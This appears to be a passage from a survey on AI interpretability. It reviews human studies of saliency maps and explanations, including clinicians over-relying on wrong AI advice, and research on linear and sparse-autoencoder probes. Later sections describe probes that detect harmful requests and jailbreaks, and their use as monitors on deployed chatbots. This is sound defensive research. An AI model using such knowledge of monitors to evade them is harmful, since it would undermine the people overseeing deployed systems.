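*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in a photograph. For each of 14 photographs, participants first studied 12 similar ones along with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each example, made with LRP, the method that had exposed the copyright tags on horse photographs. Participants earned a bonus for each correct prediction.

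Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). Showing the network's class scores made no significant difference. Even 60.7% is low, since answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%, because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs. Participants didn't know that proportion, but the comparison shows that the maps taught them little about the network.

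Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, their predictions were right for 79.4% of the photographs that the network classified correctly, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be correct on 67.3% of the photographs, but it was correct on only 42.9% of this deliberately difficult set. Participants who were shown maps still did worse than chance on both kinds of error.

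The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. Things that a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, made up 83.9% of the features named by people with maps and 54.6% of those named by people without. But someone who knows only that a network responds to legs can't predict how much the score will fall if the legs are hidden.

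Müller's review suggests that this modest result is typical. Of the 68 experiments, 47 compared saliency maps with no maps. Maps helped in some respect in 55% of these, had no effect in some respect in 70%, and did harm in 30%. The percentages overlap because one experiment can have several outcomes. They also don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 experiments reported statistical tests.

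Whether maps helped depended on the task. Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022) in which people predicted a classifier's answers. Maps helped when the classifier relied on a misleading cue, and when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help when it kept confusing two kinds of fox, probably because the maps for right and wrong answers looked almost the same. When people had to classify the images themselves, maps rarely helped, whether the images were easy or difficult. Most of the exceptions came from comparing people who used maps with random guessing, which is a very weak baseline.

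### Highlighted words and text classifiers

In 2020 Hase and Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict the outputs of models that classified text or tables of data. They found clear benefits in very few cases, although text seems well suited to explanations because people can read the highlighted words and judge whether they are relevant. LIME helped with tables, and a method that showed similar examples helped people predict how an answer would change when the input was altered. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

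Alqaraawi and colleagues summarise an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify fake reviews. Highlighting words without giving the model's answer improved their accuracy slightly, and giving the answer improved it much more. The highlighting also made people trust the answer more, even when the highlighted words had been chosen at random and so carried no information about the model.

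Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help a person and a model do better together than either does alone. They used three text tasks (judging the sentiment of beer reviews, judging the sentiment of book reviews, and answering law-school admission questions) and models about as accurate as the participants. The similar accuracy matters because anything that persuades people to agree with a much more accurate model will raise their accuracy. Working with the model helped people, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

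A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments on people working with AI, many of which did not involve text. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to this result. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved language models like today's.

### Doctors with and without explanations

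Doctors know what the evidence for a disease looks like, so they may judge a model's predictions better than lay participants do. In 2019 Sayres and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, either alone, with a model's grades, or with the grades and heat maps made by Integrated Gradients. On their own, the doctors detected 79.4% of the cases that needed attention. They detected 87.5% with the grades and 88.7% with the grades and heat maps. The grades and heat maps together improved accuracy for patients who had the disease but reduced it for patients who didn't. Müller describes the errors on patients without the disease as experts seeing problems in normal images.

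Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested what happens when the model has a systematic fault. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The clinicians, from 13 American states, read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanations highlighted parts of the chest X-ray.

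A standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not significant. The explanations were meant to show clinicians that a biased model was using irrelevant parts of the image, and if that had worked, most of the 11.3-point loss should have disappeared.

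Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result with written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, its list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone and by 7.2 points over the single diagnosis.

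The table compares the four experiments that tested a model's answer with and without an explanation. All figures are percentage-point gains over clinicians working alone, for models without a planted bias.

| Task and participants | Answer alone | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease, 10 ophthalmologists (share of cases detected) | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| Respiratory failure, 457 hospital clinicians | 2.9 | 4.4 |
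| Brain tumours, 35 neurosurgeons | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Mixed radiology cases, 101 radiologists | 5.0 | 12.2 |

The explanation can't account for all of the improvement in the last row, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the accuracy of its diagnoses from 75% to 80%, so the radiologists in that group got better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group still did better than the single-diagnosis group, by 94.0% to 89.6%, but the difference was no longer significant. The advantage was significant in a statistical model that adjusted for the correctness of the advice. The reasoning probably helped, though by less than 7.2 points. GPT-4 wrote this reasoning on request, and the experiment didn't test whether it matched the computation that produced the diagnosis.

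Different explanations can affect the same doctors differently. In a 2024 experiment by Yi and colleagues, published in *Radiology*, 220 participants, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Half of the accompanying explanations were boxes around the relevant part of the X-ray, and the others showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Radiologists had prepared both kinds by hand, so the experiment tested the effects of good explanations of each type.

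When the advice was right, doctors who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical X-rays. When it was wrong, the rates were 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with typical X-rays, a difference too small to be significant with so few cases. The doctors spent less time on advice with boxes and tended to accept it quickly, right or wrong. They didn't rate the usefulness of the two kinds of explanation significantly differently, so asking them which was better would have missed the effect. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

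More detail doesn't necessarily help either. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rezaeian and colleagues in which 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases. The clinicians' diagnoses were less accurate when the model's advice included the tumour's location and further detail about its confidence than when they saw the simplest version.

### Why wrong advice becomes convincing

Over-reliance means accepting a model's answer when one's own judgement or a closer look would have been better. Explanations can encourage it because wrong answers come with explanations just as right ones do. If a classifier mistakenly reports pneumonia, a saliency method marks the part of the lung that raised the classifier's pneumonia score. That patch may well look a little like pneumonia, which could be why the classifier made the mistake. The doctor, now checking a specific place for a specific disease,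 sees what seems to be evidence for the wrong answer.

A more faithful map wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still show only where the classifier found its evidence, not whether that evidence was good. Müller reports that people tend to assume a model is right when its map highlights an informative part of the image. Language models create the same risk because they can write a fluent justification for a wrong diagnosis.

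The clearest figures come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). They built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

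The table covers the cases in which CORA's advice could have changed the result.

| Situation | Desirable response | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

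Physicians were sensible to consider the sources, since CORA was right more often when its sources supported it. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. This pattern fits the mechanism well, but it doesn't prove that the citations caused the physicians to switch, because the numbers are small and the researchers didn't randomly assign supportive citations. Physicians who already had doubts may have judged a source more favourably, and some questions may have been misleading enough to produce both a wrong answer and a plausible source.

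Smaller studies have found similar results. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) found that explanations written by a language model made three experienced doctors significantly more likely to agree with its diagnoses. The doctors also found potential errors in 5% to 30% of the model's outputs, depending on the stage of the study. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten clinicians followed a model's predictions 86% of the time in cases chosen because the model was wrong.

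Researchers have so far had little success using explanations to prevent over-reliance. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists right and wrong suggestions about mammograms, with varying amounts of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues report that, across 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps didn't reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. They also describe an eye-tracking study in which doctors gave no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

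### When explanations helped

Explanations have helped most when they made it easier to check something specific. Müller found that they helped most consistently when users were looking for misleading cues, a task where the map directly shows which part of the image the model relied on. Even then, people may notice a strange map and still not reject the model, as the planted-shortcut experiments showed.

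In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) also matched the explanation to the question. They gave people a diagram showing several regions of an image, each sufficient for a confident classification, and how far the classifier's confidence fell as patches were removed from each region. Participants then saw two versions of an image with different parts covered and chose the one that the classifier would score higher. People did significantly better with the diagram than with ordinary saliency maps. The diagram worked because its measurements were of nearly the same kind as what they had to predict.

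Saliency maps can also help teach people to classify images. Müller describes two studies in which novices trained to tell similar categories apart using maps that showed them where to look. They later classified new images more accurately. Learners keep the benefit without the maps, and the training examples can be limited to cases where the model is known to be right.

Some researchers have tried to get people to compare possible diagnoses instead of simply agreeing with the model. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 16 readers saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and brought their trust closer to the model's actual reliability. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations using examples are more promising than heat maps. This is plausible, but these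 groups were small, and the largest study of such explanations in their review had 118 participants who were not medical experts. RSNA's experiment, which is not among the 51 studies they reviewed, found that boxes led to better diagnoses than example X-rays when the advice was right. Adding alternatives isn't enough either. When GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, radiologists accepted a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% when it gave a single diagnosis.

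Showing people how certain the model is may be more useful than showing them a heat map. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of suspicious findings in breast images, a heat map alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy, but a heat map combined with the model's certainty improved it by 2.8%. The radiologists found the heat map the least useful help, partly because it highlighted the edge of a tumour while they were looking at the tumour itself. Certainty also had the most influence on whether they changed a diagnosis. Showing certainty needs no saliency method, so experiments with heat maps should include it as a simple baseline.

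People with less expertise may gain more from explanations of a model's predictions about text. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) randomly assigned 4,302 online participants to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with its prediction and an explanation. Explanations improved participants' performance. It is much easier to check whether a written report is classified correctly than whether an X-ray shows disease, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis.

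### Heat maps in medical products

In the interview study *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists who use AI for chest X-rays named the heat map and the confidence level as the most essential features. One said the heat map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". Some also wanted to know why the software had reached its conclusion, which a heat map doesn't show. Heat maps can still save time by directing radiologists to a suspicious area, even if they don't help them judge whether the software is right about it.

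Tests of diagnostic software that displays a heat map usually don't show what the map contributes. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive-care doctors looked for collapsed lungs on X-rays, first without help and then immediately again with the software's heat map, recording a diagnosis each time. This design can show whether the software helps as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of the map from the effect of learning that the software had found something, or of looking again.

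Evidence from hospitals is scarcer still. Ud Din and colleagues classify only four of their 51 studies as tests in real or nearly real clinical work, and two of those had very different results. In 2020 an emergency department gave 45 doctors an AI's assessment of chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia, with Grad-CAM heat maps. According to the review, the doctors did not change their diagnoses. In 2025 another group reported significantly better grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres with an explainable system used during the ultrasound scan. Neither result shows the effect of the explanation alone. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients did better, or whether doctors learned over months of use when to distrust the software.

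A hospital that already has such a product could run the missing comparison at little cost. It could switch off the heat map for a random half of cases, keep the software's finding and confidence level on screen, and compare readers' errors with and without the heat map, especially when the software was wrong.

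## Training a probe and checking what it shows

Testing whether a heat map helps a doctor requires an experiment with people. Probes are easier to test because researchers can compare a probe's predictions with known labels. Some people train probes to learn what a model represents, and others train them to detect things such as harmful requests. High accuracy on new data is most of what a detector needs, but it is weak evidence about how the model works.

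### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They collect requests, label each one harmful ($y=1$) or harmless ($y=0$), run the model on all of them, and save the activations $x$ at one layer and one token. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which gives the probability that a request is harmful as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

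$$-\sum_n \big[y_n\log p_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\big] + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, most heavily when they are confident. The second keeps the probe's weights small, which matters because there may be thousands of them and only a few hundred examples. The model's own weights stay fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also describes multilayer probes, which put one or more hidden layers between the activations and the answer. These can detect properties that a linear probe misses, but their results are harder to interpret.

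Training a probe is fast once the activations are saved to disk. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50 but read saved activations for 6,000 images a second. A developer can therefore try many layers and keep the one whose probe does best on validation data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 tasks on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, and found that layer 20 worked best on average.

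The choice of token matters too. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last one, since the model has processed the whole text by then. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for harmful requests, taking the maximum over all tokens generally worked best, but using the marker that closes the user's message worked about as well. The last step is to test the probe on examples left out of training, preferably including some that differ in kind from the training data.

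### From image layers to grammar

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes as a way to compare layers. They trained a probe on the output of each block of ResNet-50 to name the object in an ImageNet photograph. The error rate fell at almost every block, from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last.

Later layers can't contain more information about the photograph than earlier ones, because they compute everything from the earlier ones. The error falls because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use. Probe accuracy therefore depends on how a layer arranges its information as well as on what it contains. It also needs a baseline, because even the layers of an untrained network cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% on handwritten digits.

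Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault. They built a 128-layer network with a connection that let the data bypass the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers. This diagnosis was practical, although deleting those layers and checking the accuracy would probably have led to the same conclusion.

Language researchers used probes mostly to study grammar. The best-known example is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. It looks for a matrix $B$ that makes the distance between two words' activations match the number of grammatical links between the words, $d_{ij}$:

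$$\|B(x_i-x_j)\|^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

Software then joins the words into the tree with the shortest total distance, and the probe's score is the share of the correct links that this tree contains.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on grammar in transformer language models. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported finding grammatical information, most often with the strongest results in the middle layers. Probes succeeded about equally often for every kind of grammar, although the models' command of grammar varied greatly between kinds. This is a reason to doubt that a successful probe means a model is good at the thing probed.

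*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 language models. It compared each model's probe scores with its score on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Differences in structural-probe scores explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Among individual kinds of grammar, only agreement between words such as "girls" and "themselves" showed a significant relationship. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word similarity, not grammar, also predicted scores on one of the grammar tests.

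These studies have changed little for people who build or choose models. Graichen and colleagues recommend how researchers should run and report their studies, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's output remain the best measure of its grammar. The studies did more to improve probing itself, because labelled examples of grammar are plentiful and researchers could use them to work out how probes give misleading results.

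### Present but unused

Activations contain a lot of information that has no effect on the output, so the main mistake to avoid is assuming that a model uses whatever a probe can find. In the X-ray research described earlier, a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, but Zech and colleagues needed another experiment to show that a pneumonia classifier relied on that information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require.

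A high score can mislead in two other ways, each of which needs a different check. The probe itself may have learned the task from its training labels, or it may be detecting a different property that correlates with the labeled one.

### Control tasks

A probe for parts of speech can do well by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag. To measure how well a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

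The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and 21.6 points on the meaningless one, so its high accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes, didn't reliably make them more selective, but shrinking the hidden layer did. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because individual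 words are easier to recognise in the first.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that good performance on random tags must come from the probe. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, got 74.48% of the random tags right, although other tests had suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. A random tag depends only on the word, and the model's activations identify the word, so they supply part of what the control task needs. Low selectivity is better treated as a warning than as proof that a probe has failed.

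Shuffling labels is still a useful control if it preserves the easy cue a probe could rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying activations from a point in a model's written reasoning will work as an intervention. Copying from early points works more often, so a probe could score well just by telling early from late. The paper therefore compares each probe with a control retrained after shuffling the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

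### Erasing the property

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations and see what happens to the output. If a probe finds the property along a direction $w$, the simplest erasure is

$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

which leaves every example with the same score on that probe. Other directions may still carry the property, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on what was left, erased its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the commonest class.

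They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so before any erasure it was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
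|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role, 41 classes | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not harm BERT's performance. BERT may have used the information in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

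The first row shows that the method can remove too much. BERT's activations have 768 numbers per word, and erasing grammatical role removed 738 directions, leaving little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of them, so those results couldn't show that BERT used the property.

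Mean Projection, one of the replacements tested, needs only one direction per class, the average activations for that class minus the average for all the others. Erasing grammatical role this way removed 41 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. With LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, accuracy fell to 86.8%. The newer methods therefore give much better evidence that BERT uses grammatical role, but the loss is 7 to 15 points rather than 87. Supplying the correct labels after erasure raised accuracy to about 97%, which suggests that the erasure had removed little else that mattered.

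*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies the same reasoning within a single probe. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split a language model's activations into features, then ranks them by how much a probe relies on them and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answers far more often than removing features that were important only for the probe.

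### Predicting activations from properties

Erasure doesn't show how much of a layer is devoted to one property or another, and probe accuracies can't be compared for this purpose. On wav2vec2, a speech model, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but the two tasks have different numbers of classes and differ in difficulty. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turned the procedure round. Their encoding probe is a regression that predicts the activations from a list of known properties, such as the speaker, the sound, the word and its grammatical role. Its error is the share of variation it fails to explain:

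$$E = \frac{\sum\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\sum\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the prediction and $\bar{x}$ the average. They then left out one property, fitted the regression again and recorded how much $E$ rose. If grammatical role only seems to be present because it goes along with particular words, leaving it out should make no difference while the words remain in the list.

In wav2vec2, leaving out the speech sound raised the error more than leaving out the speaker, even though the speaker was easier to decode. After further training to recognise speakers, the model's top layers were almost entirely about the speaker, but an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from them. In BERT, words contributed more than grammar, but grammar also contributed independently.

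The encoding probe handles correlated properties better than an ordinary probe does, but only if researchers think to list them. It still can't show that the model uses a property, and Shen and colleagues caution that properties described by more numbers have an advantage. For some jobs, an ordinary probe measures the right thing. A company worried that its speech model stores people's identities needs to know whether anyone can recover them, whether or not the model uses them.

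### Sparse autoencoder features as input

A probe can serve as a detector if it can decode the relevant information and keeps working on new kinds of input. A dense probe, which uses all the numbers in the activations, might rely on many faint cues that happen to match the labels. In 2024 and 2025, researchers tried to prevent this by training probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns activations $x$ into a long list of strengths $a$, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

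$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The simplest choice of $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and a feature is one of these directions together with its strength. Training needs a large amount of text but no labels. The penalty $\lambda\|a\|_1$ in the loss given earlier pushes most of the strengths to zero. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest strengths, and JumpReLU learns a threshold that a feature's strength must exceed. In one 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 numbers per token at each layer, the dictionary had 73,728 features, and the researchers set the number active at a time to between 80 and 320.

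To build a sparse probe, a researcher computes each feature's average strength on positive and negative examples, keeps the $k$ features with the biggest differences, and fits a logistic regression to those alone. If the features match real concepts, the probe should not depend on accidental cues and should generalise better.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested this hope in March 2025 on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They made 4,046 training examples from harmful requests in one public collection and ordinary instructions in another. To some harmful requests they added jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. They also put some harmful text inside innocuous requests, such as one that asked only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other collections and used jailbreaks and innocuous instructions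 that were not in the training data.

The dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training set well. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training set and did well on similar new examples, but distinctly worse out of distribution, where they were expected to have the advantage. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

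Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information that mattered when the requests changed. Training a dense probe on the reconstructed activations $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activations $x$ lowered its AUC by 0.002 on ordinary test data and by 0.048 out of distribution.

The dense probe was so close to perfect that no SAE could have beaten it by a useful margin. The experiment is good evidence that this detector didn't need an SAE, but harder tasks were a fairer test of whether SAEs can ever help. The team later gave SAE research lower priority, citing this result and similar ones from other groups.

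### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for those harder tasks. Their 113 datasets covered tasks such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page and whether one sentence followed logically from another. They simulated a developer who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on the test data. They first gave this developer five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a multilayer network, and then added SAE probes.

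With plenty of training data, the developer picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples or making one class rare, and still saw no meaningful gain. They also mislabeled up to half the examples and compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again the SAE probe had no advantage.

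SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets whose test data came from a different distribution than the training data. A single feature used to detect the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it represented the English phrase and did not activate on the French one.

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when it used each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the ordinary methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only one token. When the ordinary methods could also use the whole prompt, through a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE share fell to 8.7%,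 so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more tokens.

### Comparison with random features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find real features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. On average 20 were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Of the four SAE designs tested, TopK recovered 43% of the directions. The other three recovered only 7% to 9% but still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so SAEs can evidently reconstruct activations quite well from the wrong directions.

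Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions started out random and had to stay close to their starting points. The constrained versions scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs in single-feature probing (0.69 against 0.72) and in how well a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90). Both kinds did about equally well at editing one fact about a subject without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

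These directions were only partly random, since training could supply up to 36% of each one's squared length. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, one SAE design accounted for 58% of the variation instead of 85%, and another's editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. Training therefore helps, but in single-feature probing completely random directions could match trained ones, and both scored 0.70 at one setting. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any label by chance. The researchers present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. Still, it makes a successful single-feature probe weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concept.

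### Faults in the dataset

SAEs were more helpful for inspecting training data. When Smith and colleagues listed the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, one of the top features responded to question marks, because the harmful examples were all instructions while the harmless ones included questions. The two sets also had other formatting differences, such as text ending in brackets. The team removed these differences before running the comparison, and doubts it would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone. The cleaning presumably helped the dense probe too, so the SAE contributed to that probe's near-perfect score.

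Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in published datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written text, a feature for full stops and other punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled for grammar, a feature for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and many of the sentences where they differed did look ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels.

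Neither discovery strictly required an SAE. The researchers later ran the ordinary probe for AI text over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. The ordinary grammar probe also picked out mislabelled sentences. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, they say that SAEs still made the work considerably easier, because public tools already show what each feature responds to. They also expect the ordinary method to miss a cue that is only the second or third most important. An SAE therefore saves effort for someone who doesn't yet know what is wrong with their data, and it can come from a different model, because the aim is to check the data.

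### Whether the tasks were fair

A commenter on that post argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse in these comparisons. The model may not represent the property along a single direction at the chosen layer, or at any layer. The property may also be a mixture of many simpler ones. A dense probe can then combine hundreds of weak clues, while a sparse probe can use only a few. The commenter also thought it unfair to use the same layer for all tasks, because that layer was the best one for the ordinary probes. Someone replied conceding that this could favour the ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

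Smith and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own test. "Harmful intent" may depend on the labellers' judgement and not correspond to any small set of concepts in the model, although it would then be surprising that a linear probe generalised so well. But both teams had picked tasks on which they expected SAEs to do well. Even if an SAE's dictionary describes the model accurately, it is little help to a developer who wants to detect harmful requests if it has no usable entry for them.

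The objection is stronger when nobody has labels. Every comparison here trained the probe on labelled examples of a known property, which is the easiest situation for logistic regression. People who audit models use SAEs to look for behaviour they can't yet name, and a dense probe can't be trained until someone has named the behaviour and collected some examples.

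## Running probes as monitors on deployed language models

A company that runs a chatbot usually knows which kinds of misuse it wants to detect and can collect labelled examples of them, and these conditions suit an ordinary probe best. Training the chatbot to refuse harmful requests isn't enough, because attackers keep finding jailbreaks. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have therefore both deployed systems in which a probe checks conversations first and a language model examines the suspicious ones, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026.

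### Why a probe costs so little

Monitoring a chatbot with a probe costs much less than having a second language model read every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a second model about as capable as the chatbot could double the cost of the service. A probe uses activations that the chatbot already computes to write its answers, so the only extra computation is the probe's own.

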